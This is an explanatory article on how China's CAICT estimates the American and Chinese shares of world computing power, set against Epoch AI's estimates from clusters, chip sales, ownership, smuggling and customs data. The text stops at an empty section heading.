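# CAICT's estimates of the American and Chinese shares of global computing power

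## CAICT and the measurement of computing power

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, publishes estimates of the world's computing power and each country's share of it. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023 年）* (2023), a white paper on China's "computing power development index", puts the American share at 34 percent and the Chinese share at 33 percent for 2022, the same as for 2021. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and the large installations built from them, estimates that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. CAICT's total includes ordinary servers, which Epoch AI excludes, so the percentages mean little unless the reader knows which units and categories each source uses.

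### The institute and its ministry

CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees Chinese telecommunications and much of the country's technology industry. It was once called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research. China described it to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, as a think tank and research institute "directly under" the ministry (ITU, 2025). Besides writing reports, CAICT certified equipment in China's 5G trials, takes part in security reviews of network products and contributed experts to the drafting of the Cybersecurity Law, according to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a Stanford-hosted reference on Chinese technology policy. DigiChina also read the institute's white papers of that period as partly an effort by MIIT to claim a role in new technologies while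 several centres of power in Beijing were competing to set the direction.

The computing power series began in September 2021 with CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2021)*. In May of that year, four central bodies, including MIIT, had set out a network of national computing hubs and launched a programme to build capacity in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper, for users in the crowded east. In July, MIIT had issued a three-year plan for data centres, under which computing power was to grow in step with the digital economy. CAICT wrote that it created the index to give national and provincial officials a basis for such policies.

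That purpose helps explain why the measure is so broad, whereas an institute concerned only with AI would probably have started from AI chips. CAICT treats computing power as an economic input, much as economists once used electricity as a sign of industrial growth, and it calculated that each yuan invested in computing produced three to four yuan of output. The servers behind banks, online shops and government offices matter as much to that argument as the machines that train AI models.

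### Units, peak ratings and number formats

The basic unit is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. One EFLOPS, or exaflops, is 10^18 FLOPS. As a rule of thumb, CAICT said in 2021 that one EFLOPS is roughly the computing power of five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, 250,000 mainstream two-processor servers, or two million notebook computers.

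To rate an ordinary server, CAICT multiplies four numbers:

server computing power = processor chips × operations per clock cycle × clock rate × cores per processor

A server with two 24-core processors running at 2.5 billion cycles per second, in which each core can complete 32 operations per cycle, is rated at 2 × 32 × 2.5 billion × 24, or 3.84 trillion operations per second. That is close to the four trillion implied by the rule that 250,000 servers provide one EFLOPS. This rating is a peak, the speed the hardware would reach if every core did useful arithmetic in every cycle. The formula doesn't account for how much the server is used, so a machine that is idle all year adds as much to the total as an identical one that runs day and night.

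The rating also depends on how precisely the machine stores its numbers. FP32, or single precision, uses 32 binary digits for each number, and FP16, or half precision, uses 16. Scientific work often needs the 64 digits of FP64. Deep learning can use the less precise FP16, so chip makers have built circuits that do FP16 arithmetic very fast. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, lists 19.5 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in FP32 and 312 teraflops in FP16. Because the FP16 rating is sixteen times the FP32 rating for the same chip, a total in EFLOPS is nearly meaningless unless the number format is stated.

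CAICT measures ordinary servers in FP32, AI servers in FP16 and supercomputers in FP64, then converts the figures to FP32 and adds them up. CAICT gives no conversion rate in the 2023 edition. This omission matters because halving the A100's FP16 rating would give 156 teraflops, eight times the chip's listed FP32 speed.

Some comparisons have mixed number formats. *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), a Henan government news report, presents 788 EFLOPS of AI computing power in June 2025 as a significant increase on 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. But Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives the 788 figure in FP16, while the 90 is part of a national total in FP32. Some of the apparent ninefold growth in six months is therefore due to the change of format.

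### What CAICT counts

CAICT divides computing power into three categories. General-purpose computing power, which it calls "basic", comes from servers that run on ordinary processors. AI computing power, which it calls "intelligent", comes from servers with accelerator chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), for training and running AI models. Supercomputing power comes from the machines that scientists and engineers use for large simulations. CAICT estimates it mainly from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and a similar Chinese list of one hundred. It relies mainly on results from LINPACK, a standard test run on the machines themselves, so this estimate depends more on measured speed than the other two do.

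CAICT estimates that general-purpose servers supplied 95 percent of China's computing power in 2016 and 57 percent in 2020. Its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), the successor to the white papers, gives their 2023 share as 32 percent, with AI servers at two thirds and supercomputers at about 1 percent. The categories have become harder to separate. Supercomputing centres now install GPUs, and internet companies run some of the machines on the Chinese supercomputer list commercially, so one installation could in principle be counted both as AI servers and as a supercomputer. Because supercomputers supply only about 1 percent of China's total, any such double counting can hardly change the national shares.

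CAICT counts only what it calls more intensive and larger-scale forms of computing, so it omits personal computers, phones and other terminals, and "edge" devices, the small computers that process data close to where it arises, for instance in a factory. By CAICT's rule of thumb, a hundred million notebooks would amount to 50 EFLOPS, more than a third of the 135 EFLOPS it estimated for all of China in 2020. In a study that CAICT consulted, the consultancy Roland Berger and the equipment maker Huawei instead estimated each country's computing power across cloud, edge and terminal devices together. Neither boundary is wrong, but CAICT's shares of "the world's computing power" cover only servers and supercomputers.

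The Chinese figures also exclude Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. CAICT attributes this to limited data availability and continuity.

### The device figure and the infrastructure figure

CAICT's editions since 2022 contain two totals for China, which readers often confuse. The device figure is CAICT's own estimate of the computing power of all servers shipped in the country over the last six years, plus supercomputers. The infrastructure figure is the combined computing power of data centres and "intelligent computing centres", which are facilities built for AI. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) gives a device figure of 202 EFLOPS and an infrastructure figure of 140 EFLOPS for 2021. The gap has since grown.

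| Year | Device figure (EFLOPS) | Infrastructure figure (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 202 | 140 |
| 2022 | 302 | 180 |
| 2023 | 435 | 230 |

The infrastructure figure for the end of 2024 was 280 EFLOPS, which the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) explicitly gives in FP32. The figures for 2022 and 2023 are also in FP32.

CAICT gives a world total only for devices, which it estimates with the same shipment method it uses for China. China's devices accounted for 302 EFLOPS in 2022, or 33 percent of the world total of 906. For infrastructure, CAICT reports that China ranks second in the world but gives no global total from which to calculate a share. The device total can't be used instead, because it measures a different kind of computing power. Dividing China's 180 EFLOPS of infrastructure in 2022 by the 906 EFLOPS of devices worldwide gives 20 percent, which is not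 a valid share and does not contradict CAICT's 33 percent.

Official targets can cause the same confusion. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued jointly with five other bodies, calls for China's computing power to exceed 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with AI making up 35 percent. By the device figure, China had already passed 300 EFLOPS in 2022. The target makes sense only on the infrastructure scale, by which China had 180 EFLOPS that year.

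CAICT's server counts do not fit well with the idea that the infrastructure figure is the part of the device figure that sits in large facilities. CAICT reports that more than 20 million servers were at work in Chinese data centres at the end of 2022, and that about 21.7 million had shipped over the preceding six years. Although these counts are nearly equal, the device figure is two thirds larger than the infrastructure figure. A year later, the data centres held more than 25 million servers, but only about 23 million had shipped over the preceding six years. Some of those machines must be older than six years, or the two counts define a server differently.

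The larger difference is in AI computing. AI made up 90 of the 280 EFLOPS of infrastructure computing power at the end of 2024, according to MIIT numbers that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reproduces. The device figure for a year earlier includes 289 EFLOPS from AI servers, more than three times as much. Even allowing for a year's growth, the infrastructure total has more computing power of other kinds, about 190 EFLOPS compared with about 146 in the device figure. Many AI servers may be in places that the ministry doesn't count, or the two methods may assign different computing power to the same server. CAICT prints the two totals side by side in its 2023 edition without reconciling them. The discrepancy matters because the global shares are based on the device figure, and AI servers make up most of it.

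The totals also do not come from independent institutions. CAICT credits the infrastructure figure to MIIT in the body of the 2023 edition and to its own data centre statistics in the appendix. Agreement between the ministry and its institute therefore does not confirm the figure.

Since 2025 officials have tended to publicise AI computing power by itself. The most recent figure, in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), is 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) for the end of 2025. It does not continue the FP32 series of 180, 230 and 280 EFLOPS.

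### The index and its namesakes

The "index" in the titles of CAICT's reports rates Chinese provinces. CAICT calculates its estimates of global shares separately in the same reports.

Version 1.0, from 2021, had three dimensions: the scale of computing power, its environment (network connections and spending on information technology) and its application. CAICT asked experts to score the relative importance of the indicators and used the analytic hierarchy process, a standard technique for ranking criteria, to turn their scores into weights. Each province received up to 100 points on each indicator, depending on how close it was to a target for five years ahead, which experts also helped to set. The province's overall score was the sum of its weighted points.

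In version 2.0, released in 2022, CAICT added the computing industry and computing technology as dimensions, for a total of five. Version 3.0, in the January 2025 edition, keeps five dimensions but changes their indicators. CAICT dropped infrastructure computing power, citing the availability and representativeness of data. It added the number of a province's projects that MIIT selected as model cases of advanced computing, so the ministry's selections can raise a province's score.

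Many of the indicators, such as patents, software revenue and the output of integrated circuits, have little to do with how much computing power a province has. Guangdong's score for the computing industry fell from almost 110 to 96 between 2022 and 2023, largely because its factories' output of servers and similar machines fell from 11 million to 8.2 million. This does not imply that Guangdong had less computing power to use. CAICT's index is also distinct from the China Composite Computing Power Index, which covers storage and networks as well as computing. MIIT promises in its action plan to keep publishing the composite index.

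A third index, the Global Computing Index, does compare countries. Produced by the market research firm IDC, the Chinese server maker Inspur and Tsinghua University, it rates 15 countries on computing capability, efficiency, level of application and supporting infrastructure. In the 2022–2023 edition, published by Inspur's server business, IEIT Systems (2023), the United States scored 82 points for 2022 and China 71. These composite scores cannot be converted into shares of global computing power, and their ratio does not mean that China had 87 percent as much computing power as the United States. The index is mainly used to relate computing to economic growth. In IEIT Systems' *Global Computing Index 2021-2022* (2023), each additional point is associated with a 0.18 percent rise in a country's GDP. Inspur has a commercial interest in this correlation because it sells servers.

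## CAICT's estimates from 2020 to 2023

CAICT published four estimates of national shares between September 2021 and January 2025, all based on devices rather than infrastructure. China trailed the United States by five percentage points or less in the first three estimates and by ten in the fourth.

### The case for counting every server

In its first white paper, CAICT defines computing power as the ability of equipment to process data and produce a result. It cites the economist William Nordhaus, who described computing power as the amount of information that equipment can process per second. Neither definition is specific to AI. CAICT also gives a broader definition in Marxist economic terms, in which data are the means of production, computing power is the productive force and algorithms are the relations of production.

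During the pandemic, ordinary servers ran China's "itinerary card", a phone app that verified where people had travelled. In August 2021 the app answered more than 25 million queries a day, and CAICT estimated that it needed over 50 petaflops, or 0.05 EFLOPS, of general-purpose computing power. In the 2022 edition, CAICT estimates that internet companies accounted for half of Chinese demand in 2021, followed by government with 12 percent, services with 10, telecommunications with 7 and finance with 6.

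CAICT also cites a link between computing power and national income. In every data year from 2020 to 2023, 17 of the 20 countries with the most computing power were also among the 20 largest economies. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because large economies buy more of most things and would rank near the top in a count of all servers even if computing did nothing for growth. Still, a measure meant to describe the whole digital economy has to include the servers that most of that economy runs on.

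### From shipments to exaflops

No one has a census of the world's servers, so CAICT infers the number in use from sales. Chinese asset standards generally give a server a service life of six years, CAICT explains, so shipments over the latest six years should come close to the total stock. It multiplies each year's shipments by the average computing power of a server in that year and adds up the six results:

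general-purpose computing power = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped in the year × average computing power per server in that year)

The estimate for 2023 therefore covers servers shipped from 2018 to 2023. Each new estimate adds the latest year's shipments and drops the oldest year's. World server shipments fell by 21 percent in 2023, to 11.97 million, but CAICT's estimate of the world's general-purpose computing power rose from 440 to 497 EFLOPS, because the servers shipped that year had more total computing power than those shipped in 2017. The method counts every server for six years, even if it is scrapped after four or runs for eight.

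CAICT now uses the same formula for AI computing power, with AI servers in place of ordinary ones. The 2021 edition instead multiplied each year's shipments of AI accelerator chips by the average computing power of a chip, and the 2022 edition used the server formula. CAICT reports that China's AI computing power grew 85 percent in 2021, which is the increase from the old figure of 56 EFLOPS for 2020 to the new figure of 104 for 2021. It apparently did not recalculate the 2020 figure with the new method, so some of the increase may come from the switch.

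Supercomputers need no such formula, because CAICT can add up individual machines from the published rankings and manufacturers' data.

The shipment counts come from outside organizations. On its charts of global shares, CAICT credits the market research firms IDC and Gartner alongside the TOP500. The appendix to the January 2025 edition also lists Counterpoint, TrendForce, Mercury Research and the trade statistics body WSTS as sources on servers, AI servers and chips. This gives the estimates some independence from the Chinese government, but CAICT itself converts the shipments into exaflops. The January 2025 edition includes China's shipments for 2023, which were 3.887 million general-purpose servers and 330,000 AI servers. It omits the corresponding American numbers and the average computing power that CAICT assigned to each year's machines, so readers can check the final addition but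 not most of the figures that go into it.

Because the method follows shipments, it assigns a machine to the market that bought it, regardless of who designed its chips. According to CAICT, Nvidia's processors held about 95 percent of the Chinese AI server market in 2020, so China's large share of AI computing power that year consisted mostly of American-designed hardware. The estimates describe where computing power was installed and don't measure each country's ability to build it.

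### The series

The four editions give the following results. The first two columns of shares cover all computing power, and the last two cover AI computing power only.

| Data year | Published | World total (EFLOPS) | US share | Chinese share | US share of AI | Chinese share of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | September 2021 | 429 | 36% | 31% | 19% | 52% |
| 2021 | November 2022 | 615 | 34% | 33% | 28% | 45% |
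| 2022 | September 2023 | 906 | 34% | 33% | 31% | 39% |
| 2023 | January 2025 | 1,397 | 41% | 31% | 43% | 33% |

The two countries' shares of overall computing power were almost level for two years, and then the United States suddenly moved ahead. Their shares of AI computing power changed more steadily. China's fell by six or seven points every year, from just over half to a third, while the American share more than doubled.

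China's AI computing power grew by 85, 72 and 62 percent in 2021, 2022 and 2023, while the world's grew by 117, 94 and 94 percent. China's share of AI computing power therefore fell, but it still held 33 percent of all computing power in 2021 and 2022 because AI servers, the fastest-growing category, made up more of its total than of the world's. In 2020 they supplied 41 percent of China's computing power and 25 percent of the world's. By 2023 the figures were 67 and 63 percent, so this advantage had almost disappeared.

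CAICT changed its commentary as the numbers changed. In the 2021 and 2022 editions, it wrote that the gap with the United States in general-purpose computing power was "shrinking continuously". China's total computing power grew faster than the world's in the first three data years, but in 2023 it grew by 44 percent while the world's grew by 54 percent. In the preface to the January 2025 edition, CAICT instead compares average growth over eight years, and China is still ahead by that measure.

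### Rebuilding the near tie of 2021

For 2021, CAICT gives the world and Chinese totals in each category, along with the American shares. These figures are enough to reconstruct how CAICT arrived at almost equal estimates for the two countries. The American quantities in the table are the published shares multiplied by the world totals.

| Category | World (EFLOPS) | United States (EFLOPS) | China (EFLOPS) |
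|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 369 | 137 (37%) | 95 (26%) |
| AI | 232 | 65 (28%) | 104 (45%) |
| Supercomputing | 14 | 7 (48%) | 3 (18%) |
| All | 615 | 208 (34%) | 202 (33%) |

The printed American entries add up to 209 because of rounding. The results match CAICT's headline shares, so the published numbers are at least consistent with each other.

The United States was ahead by about 42 EFLOPS in ordinary servers and by about 4 in supercomputers, but China's lead of 39 in AI servers offset most of that. Without AI servers, the world total falls to 383 EFLOPS, of which the United States has about 37 percent and China 26. The near tie of 34 and 33 percent therefore depends on the finding that China had 60 percent more AI computing power than the United States at the end of 2021.

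The tie also depends on how CAICT converts the FP16 ratings of AI servers to FP32. A different conversion rate would change AI's share of total computing power, but not each country's share of AI computing power. If every AI server counted for half as much, the United States would have 35 percent of the total for 2021 and China 30 percent, whereas if every AI server counted for twice as much, China would lead with 36 percent to 32 percent.

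The same calculation for 2022 gives an even closer result. CAICT's world totals are 440 EFLOPS for general-purpose computing, 451 for AI and 16 for supercomputers. The American shares of 35, 31 and 47 percent come to about 301 EFLOPS, while China's own categories add up to 302. CAICT puts the United States one percentage point ahead, but percentages rounded to whole numbers aren't precise enough to establish a difference of one EFLOPS. The 2022 data show only that each country had about a third of the world total.

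### The American overtaking in the 2023 data

In the body of the January 2025 edition, CAICT writes that American computing power had grown rapidly and "opened up a gap" with China, and that the American share was now ten points higher. For AI computing power, it places the United States first in the world, using the verb *fanchao*, which means to overtake a rival after trailing. It bases this ranking on the estimated computing power of AI servers over the last six years. In the next sentences CAICT mentions Western restrictions on chip exports but does not name them as the cause. The preface gives the Chinese share, 31 percent, but not the American one, which the prefaces of 2022 and 2023 also left out.

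Nearly all of the shift comes from AI servers. CAICT's shares imply that American AI computing power rose from about 140 EFLOPS in 2022 to about 376 in 2023, while China's rose from 179 to 289. The United States accounted for more than half of the world's increase in AI computing power that year. General-purpose computing power grew at about the same pace in both countries, from 154 to 179 EFLOPS in the United States and from 120 to 140 in China.

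The market data that CAICT cites also show faster growth worldwide than in China. Shipments of AI servers rose by 34.5 percent worldwide in 2023, according to TrendForce, and by 15 percent in China. Spending on AI servers grew by 157 percent worldwide, to 47 billion dollars, and the Chinese market for accelerated servers grew by 104 percent, to 9.4 billion dollars. CAICT attributes the worldwide growth to large AI models and estimates that the computing power used to train models nearly doubled, to 357 EFLOPS.

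In CAICT's figures for 2023, the United States leads in all three categories, with 36 percent of general-purpose computing power to China's 28, 43 percent of AI computing power to 33, and 54 percent of supercomputing power to 20. Unlike in 2021, the United States therefore ranks first overall at any rate of conversion between number formats. The size of its lead still depends on the average computing power that CAICT assumes for an AI server in each country.

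CAICT has not withdrawn its earlier estimates. The 41 and 31 percent shares apply to 2023, and CAICT did not restate the shares for previous years. It calculates the growth rates in the January 2025 edition from the old figures. For example, the 62 percent growth in China's AI computing power starts from the 178.5 EFLOPS published for 2022. CAICT's estimates therefore still put the two countries almost level in 2022 and ten percentage points apart in 2023.

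### Later reports and quotation abroad

The January 2025 edition appears to be the latest in the series. No CAICT estimate of the American or Chinese share for 2024 or 2025 had been found by early December 2026. The series gives only forecasts for later years. CAICT expected China's AI computing power to pass 1,000 EFLOPS by 2026 and the world's total computing power to exceed 16,000 EFLOPS by 2030, down from the more than 20,000 it had forecast for 2030 in the 2023 edition.

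CAICT has since published related figures that do not extend the series. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2025), a report on the economics of computing power, gives China's AI computing power as 748 EFLOPS in March 2025. That figure is in FP16, so it cannot be compared directly with the 289 EFLOPS for 2023, which is in FP32.

Two CAICT reports give very different figures for what they both call Europe's share of global computing power. The January 2025 edition gives 15 percent, while *智能算力服务研究报告 (2026 年)* (2026), a report on AI computing services, gives only 3 to 5 percent. The lower figure appears in a discussion of the European Union's plans for AI computing centres, in a table that CAICT compiled from public information. CAICT probably borrowed it from a source with a narrower scope, since Europe's share is unlikely to have fallen that far within about two years.

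The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the first two editions into English from the copies on CAICT's website. The 2023 and January 2025 editions circulate as copies on other websites, and anyone citing them should say so. The growth rates in these copies agree with the totals in the preceding editions, so it is unlikely that anyone altered the main figures.

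CSET's introductions to CAICT's reports differ in how accurately they present the estimates. For the 2021 edition, CSET quotes China's total of 135 exaflops and lists the devices and regions that the estimate excludes. For the 2022 edition, it lists no exclusions and misdates the findings, describing the state of computing power "as of late 2022" and reporting that China's growth outpaced the world average in 2022, when the data are for 2021. CAICT's estimates for 2022, published ten months later, again put China's growth above the average, by 50 percent to 47, so the claim about growth was still correct. The same mistake with the January 2025 edition, whose Chinese title bears the year 2024, would present the 41 and 31 percent as figures for 2024 or even 2025.

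## The evidence for a large American lead

Researchers who study frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, need a narrower measure than CAICT's. Companies train these models on clusters of many thousands of AI chips, which no number of ordinary web servers can replace. The useful comparison is therefore how many advanced AI chips each country has, which kinds, and where. Epoch AI has made this comparison in two ways, by searching for individual clusters and by tracing chip sales and imports. Both methods show the United States far ahead, with estimates for China ranging from 5 to 15 percent of the world total.

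### The search for clusters

The figures of 75 and 15 percent come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They built a new dataset because the TOP500, CAICT's main source on supercomputers, is a poor guide to AI computing power. Owners submit their systems voluntarily, cloud companies gain little from doing it, and Chinese owners stopped in 2022. The TOP500's LINPACK test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, while many AI systems now use 8-bit. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar LINPACK results, 0.56 and 0.44 EFLOPS, but Eagle's 8-bit rating is almost seven times Fugaku's.

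The study defines an AI cluster as a group of AI chips on one continuous campus that, when the group began operating, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading cluster. The threshold rises as the leading cluster's performance increases. In March 2025 it was about 2,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

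To find possible clusters, the researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" over successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, plus searches by country and year. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, then checked the roughly 2,500 resulting candidates by hand. They added systems from the TOP500, Epoch AI's records of notable AI models and published lists. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for clusters in China and Hong Kong. The paper omits details of the Chinese search, which the researchers share only on request because some Chinese web pages have disappeared or been replaced with malware after public reports cited them.

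The search produced 825 entries. The researchers removed 113 planned systems, 99 that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single clusters and 15 whose existence was too uncertain, which left 470. For each one they multiplied the number of chips by the manufacturer's advertised peak speed, usually in FP16, so the results are peak ratings, like CAICT's. Colossus, the xAI cluster that led the world in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and a rating of 198 EFLOPS.

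### The result and its number format

In March 2025 the American clusters in the dataset had a combined 910 EFLOPS in FP16, the Chinese clusters had 190 and those in the European Union had 56. These totals are the basis for the shares of about 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, a ratio of almost five to one.

The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, with 850,000 in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union, an American-to-Chinese ratio of almost eight to one. (Pilz and colleagues write "almost 9 times", which neither set of numbers supports.) To convert a cluster, they divide its speed in the lowest precision its chips support by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its FP16 speed. A cluster with no 8-bit rating therefore counts for half as much as it would in an FP16 comparison, and this probably affects more of the Chinese systems. China's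 share of the dataset is at most 11 percent in H100-equivalents, so the 15 percent figure should be cited as an FP16 share.

China's share rose from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, then fell. CAICT's estimates of China's share of AI computing power also fall in the later years. The researchers are unsure whether the earlier rise was real, because they know of few of the clusters that existed at the time.

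### Clusters that nobody reports

The researchers estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI cluster performance. It includes about 43 percent of Meta's reported H100s, about 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's. Coverage of the large Chinese internet companies is worse. The dataset includes 3 percent of the H100-generation Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly owns and none of Tencent's.

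Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, give a performance figure without stating the number format, or combine several campuses in one total. Owners also have reasons to withhold details. The US government placed several Chinese supercomputing organisations under trade restrictions after they publicised their machines, and some newer clusters may contain chips that reached China illegally.

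Pilz and colleagues reply that the shares are still broadly representative, because their dataset misses clusters at similar rates in both countries. For China, they compared the dataset with an estimate of the country's total FP16 computing power by IDC, one of the firms whose shipment counts CAICT uses. The dataset contained between 10 and 20 percent of that total at the end of every year from 2020 to 2024. They found no comparable total for the United States, so they judged American coverage from chip production and company holdings.

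The Chinese coverage rate also changes over time. It doubled from 10 percent at the end of 2023 to 20 percent a year later, as the Chinese performance in the dataset grew 3.5-fold while IDC's total grew only 1.7-fold. A change in China's share from one year to the next may therefore come from better searching rather than new construction.

Uneven coverage could shrink the American lead considerably but probably would not reverse it. If the researchers had found 20 percent of American performance and only 10 percent of Chinese, the least favourable combination in their range, the true ratio would still be about 2.4 to one in FP16. A comparison with IDC's total for China also shows an American lead, without any assumption about American coverage. IDC put China's entire FP16 computing power at 725 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. The American clusters that the researchers had located by March 2025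 came to 910 EFLOPS, and they were a small part of what the United States had.

A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) extends the cluster comparison to July 2025 and describes the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The note uses Epoch AI's dataset, so it adds no independent evidence. The figures are lower bounds on the quantity of Chinese computing power, but China's share isn't necessarily a lower bound, because the dataset omits most American clusters too.

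### From chip sales to H100-equivalents

Sales data largely avoid the problem of secret clusters, because Nvidia reports its revenue even when a buyer never announces what it built. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using the company's earnings commentary, then divides each model's portion by an estimated average price to get a number of chips. It estimates the number of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. It relies mainly on a company disclosure for Amazon's chips and on outside analysts for Huawei's.

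The next step accounts for the speed of each chip model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* now defines one H100-equivalent as the H100's peak speed in dense 8-bit arithmetic. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, shows how much this step matters for China. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government restricted the chip in April 2025. At about $12,000 each, that is 1.5 million chips. An H20 has roughly a seventh of the H100's rated speed, so these chips amount to a little over 210,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 220,000 that Epoch AI reports. But the H20's fast memory lets it match the H100 on some tasks when running finished models, so H100-equivalents understate what these chips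 can do for Chinese users. The measure may overstate the value of chips designed in China, which have less mature software.

Epoch AI's chip counts can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's 90 percent ranges are wider than these differences, extending by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction for most estimates. The model doesn't subtract retired chips and leaves out smaller chip designers.

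Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on the first release of the sales data in January 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were in operation, assuming chips enter use three months after sale.

These totals went out of date quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

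### Owners and smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the world total among companies. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25 percent. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

The five companies' 71 percent leaves out other American owners, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, and includes chips that the five keep in other countries, so it is not the American share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips, regardless of where they are or who rents them.

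Epoch AI estimates the Chinese holdings by counting all of Huawei's AI chips, the Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market, and 10 to 20 percent of the A100s sold before export controls began in 2022. The 5 percent figure excludes smuggled chips. When Epoch AI published it, the reply to objections about this omission was that smuggling probably didn't involve the millions of chips China would need to come close to the large American companies.

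Later that month, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Part of the estimate starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news investigations allege were diverted, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The rest multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that the authorities and journalists detect, which ranges from about 10 to 80 percent in the model.

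Nvidia's sales already include smuggled chips, so counting those chips as China's raises its share without changing the world total. Adding the median smuggling estimate to China's official holdings raises its share from 5 percent to about 9 percent at the end of 2025, and the range for smuggling alone would put it between 7 and 14 percent. These corrections are large but leave China well behind. The calculation also covers the main sources from which a secret cluster could get its chips, whether or not anyone has seen the cluster.

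Other estimates of smuggling are similar, partly because they share assumptions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, from which it estimated a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Using its full model, it estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI built its model of the grey market on this work, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and arrived at a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

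### The evidence from customs records

In October 2026 Epoch AI released estimates based on customs records and domestic production data, rather than on announcements or chipmakers' accounts, that tracked AI chips to the countries where they ended up. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

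The method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The article, which wrongly places Epoch AI at the University of Washington, puts the American share of new AI computing power at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. It puts China's share at 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because Chinese buyers depend more on slower chips.

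Customs records can also reveal part of the illegal trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

| What Epoch AI counts | Period | United States | China |
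|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 performance of known clusters | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Computing power by owner, without smuggled chips | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% |
| Computing power by destination | Since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

The customs estimate is the best of the three for comparing countries because it is the newest and tracks where chips go, even when no one announces a cluster. The estimates use different evidence, but one organisation produced or co-produced them all, so an error in its speed ratings for Chinese chips could affect all three.

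Data on individual sites also suggest a large American lead. According to Epoch AI, every data centre that has held the record for computing power since August 2024 is in the United States. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent as much by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips.

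## Why the estimates disagree

CAICT's latest shares give the United States 1.3 times as much computing power as China, while Epoch AI's estimates give it at least five times as much. The usual explanation, that CAICT counts ordinary servers and Epoch AI doesn't, accounts for only part of the difference. The two also disagree about AI hardware. They measure it in different years, and CAICT appears to give Chinese AI servers nearly the same average speed as servers elsewhere.

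### Ordinary servers

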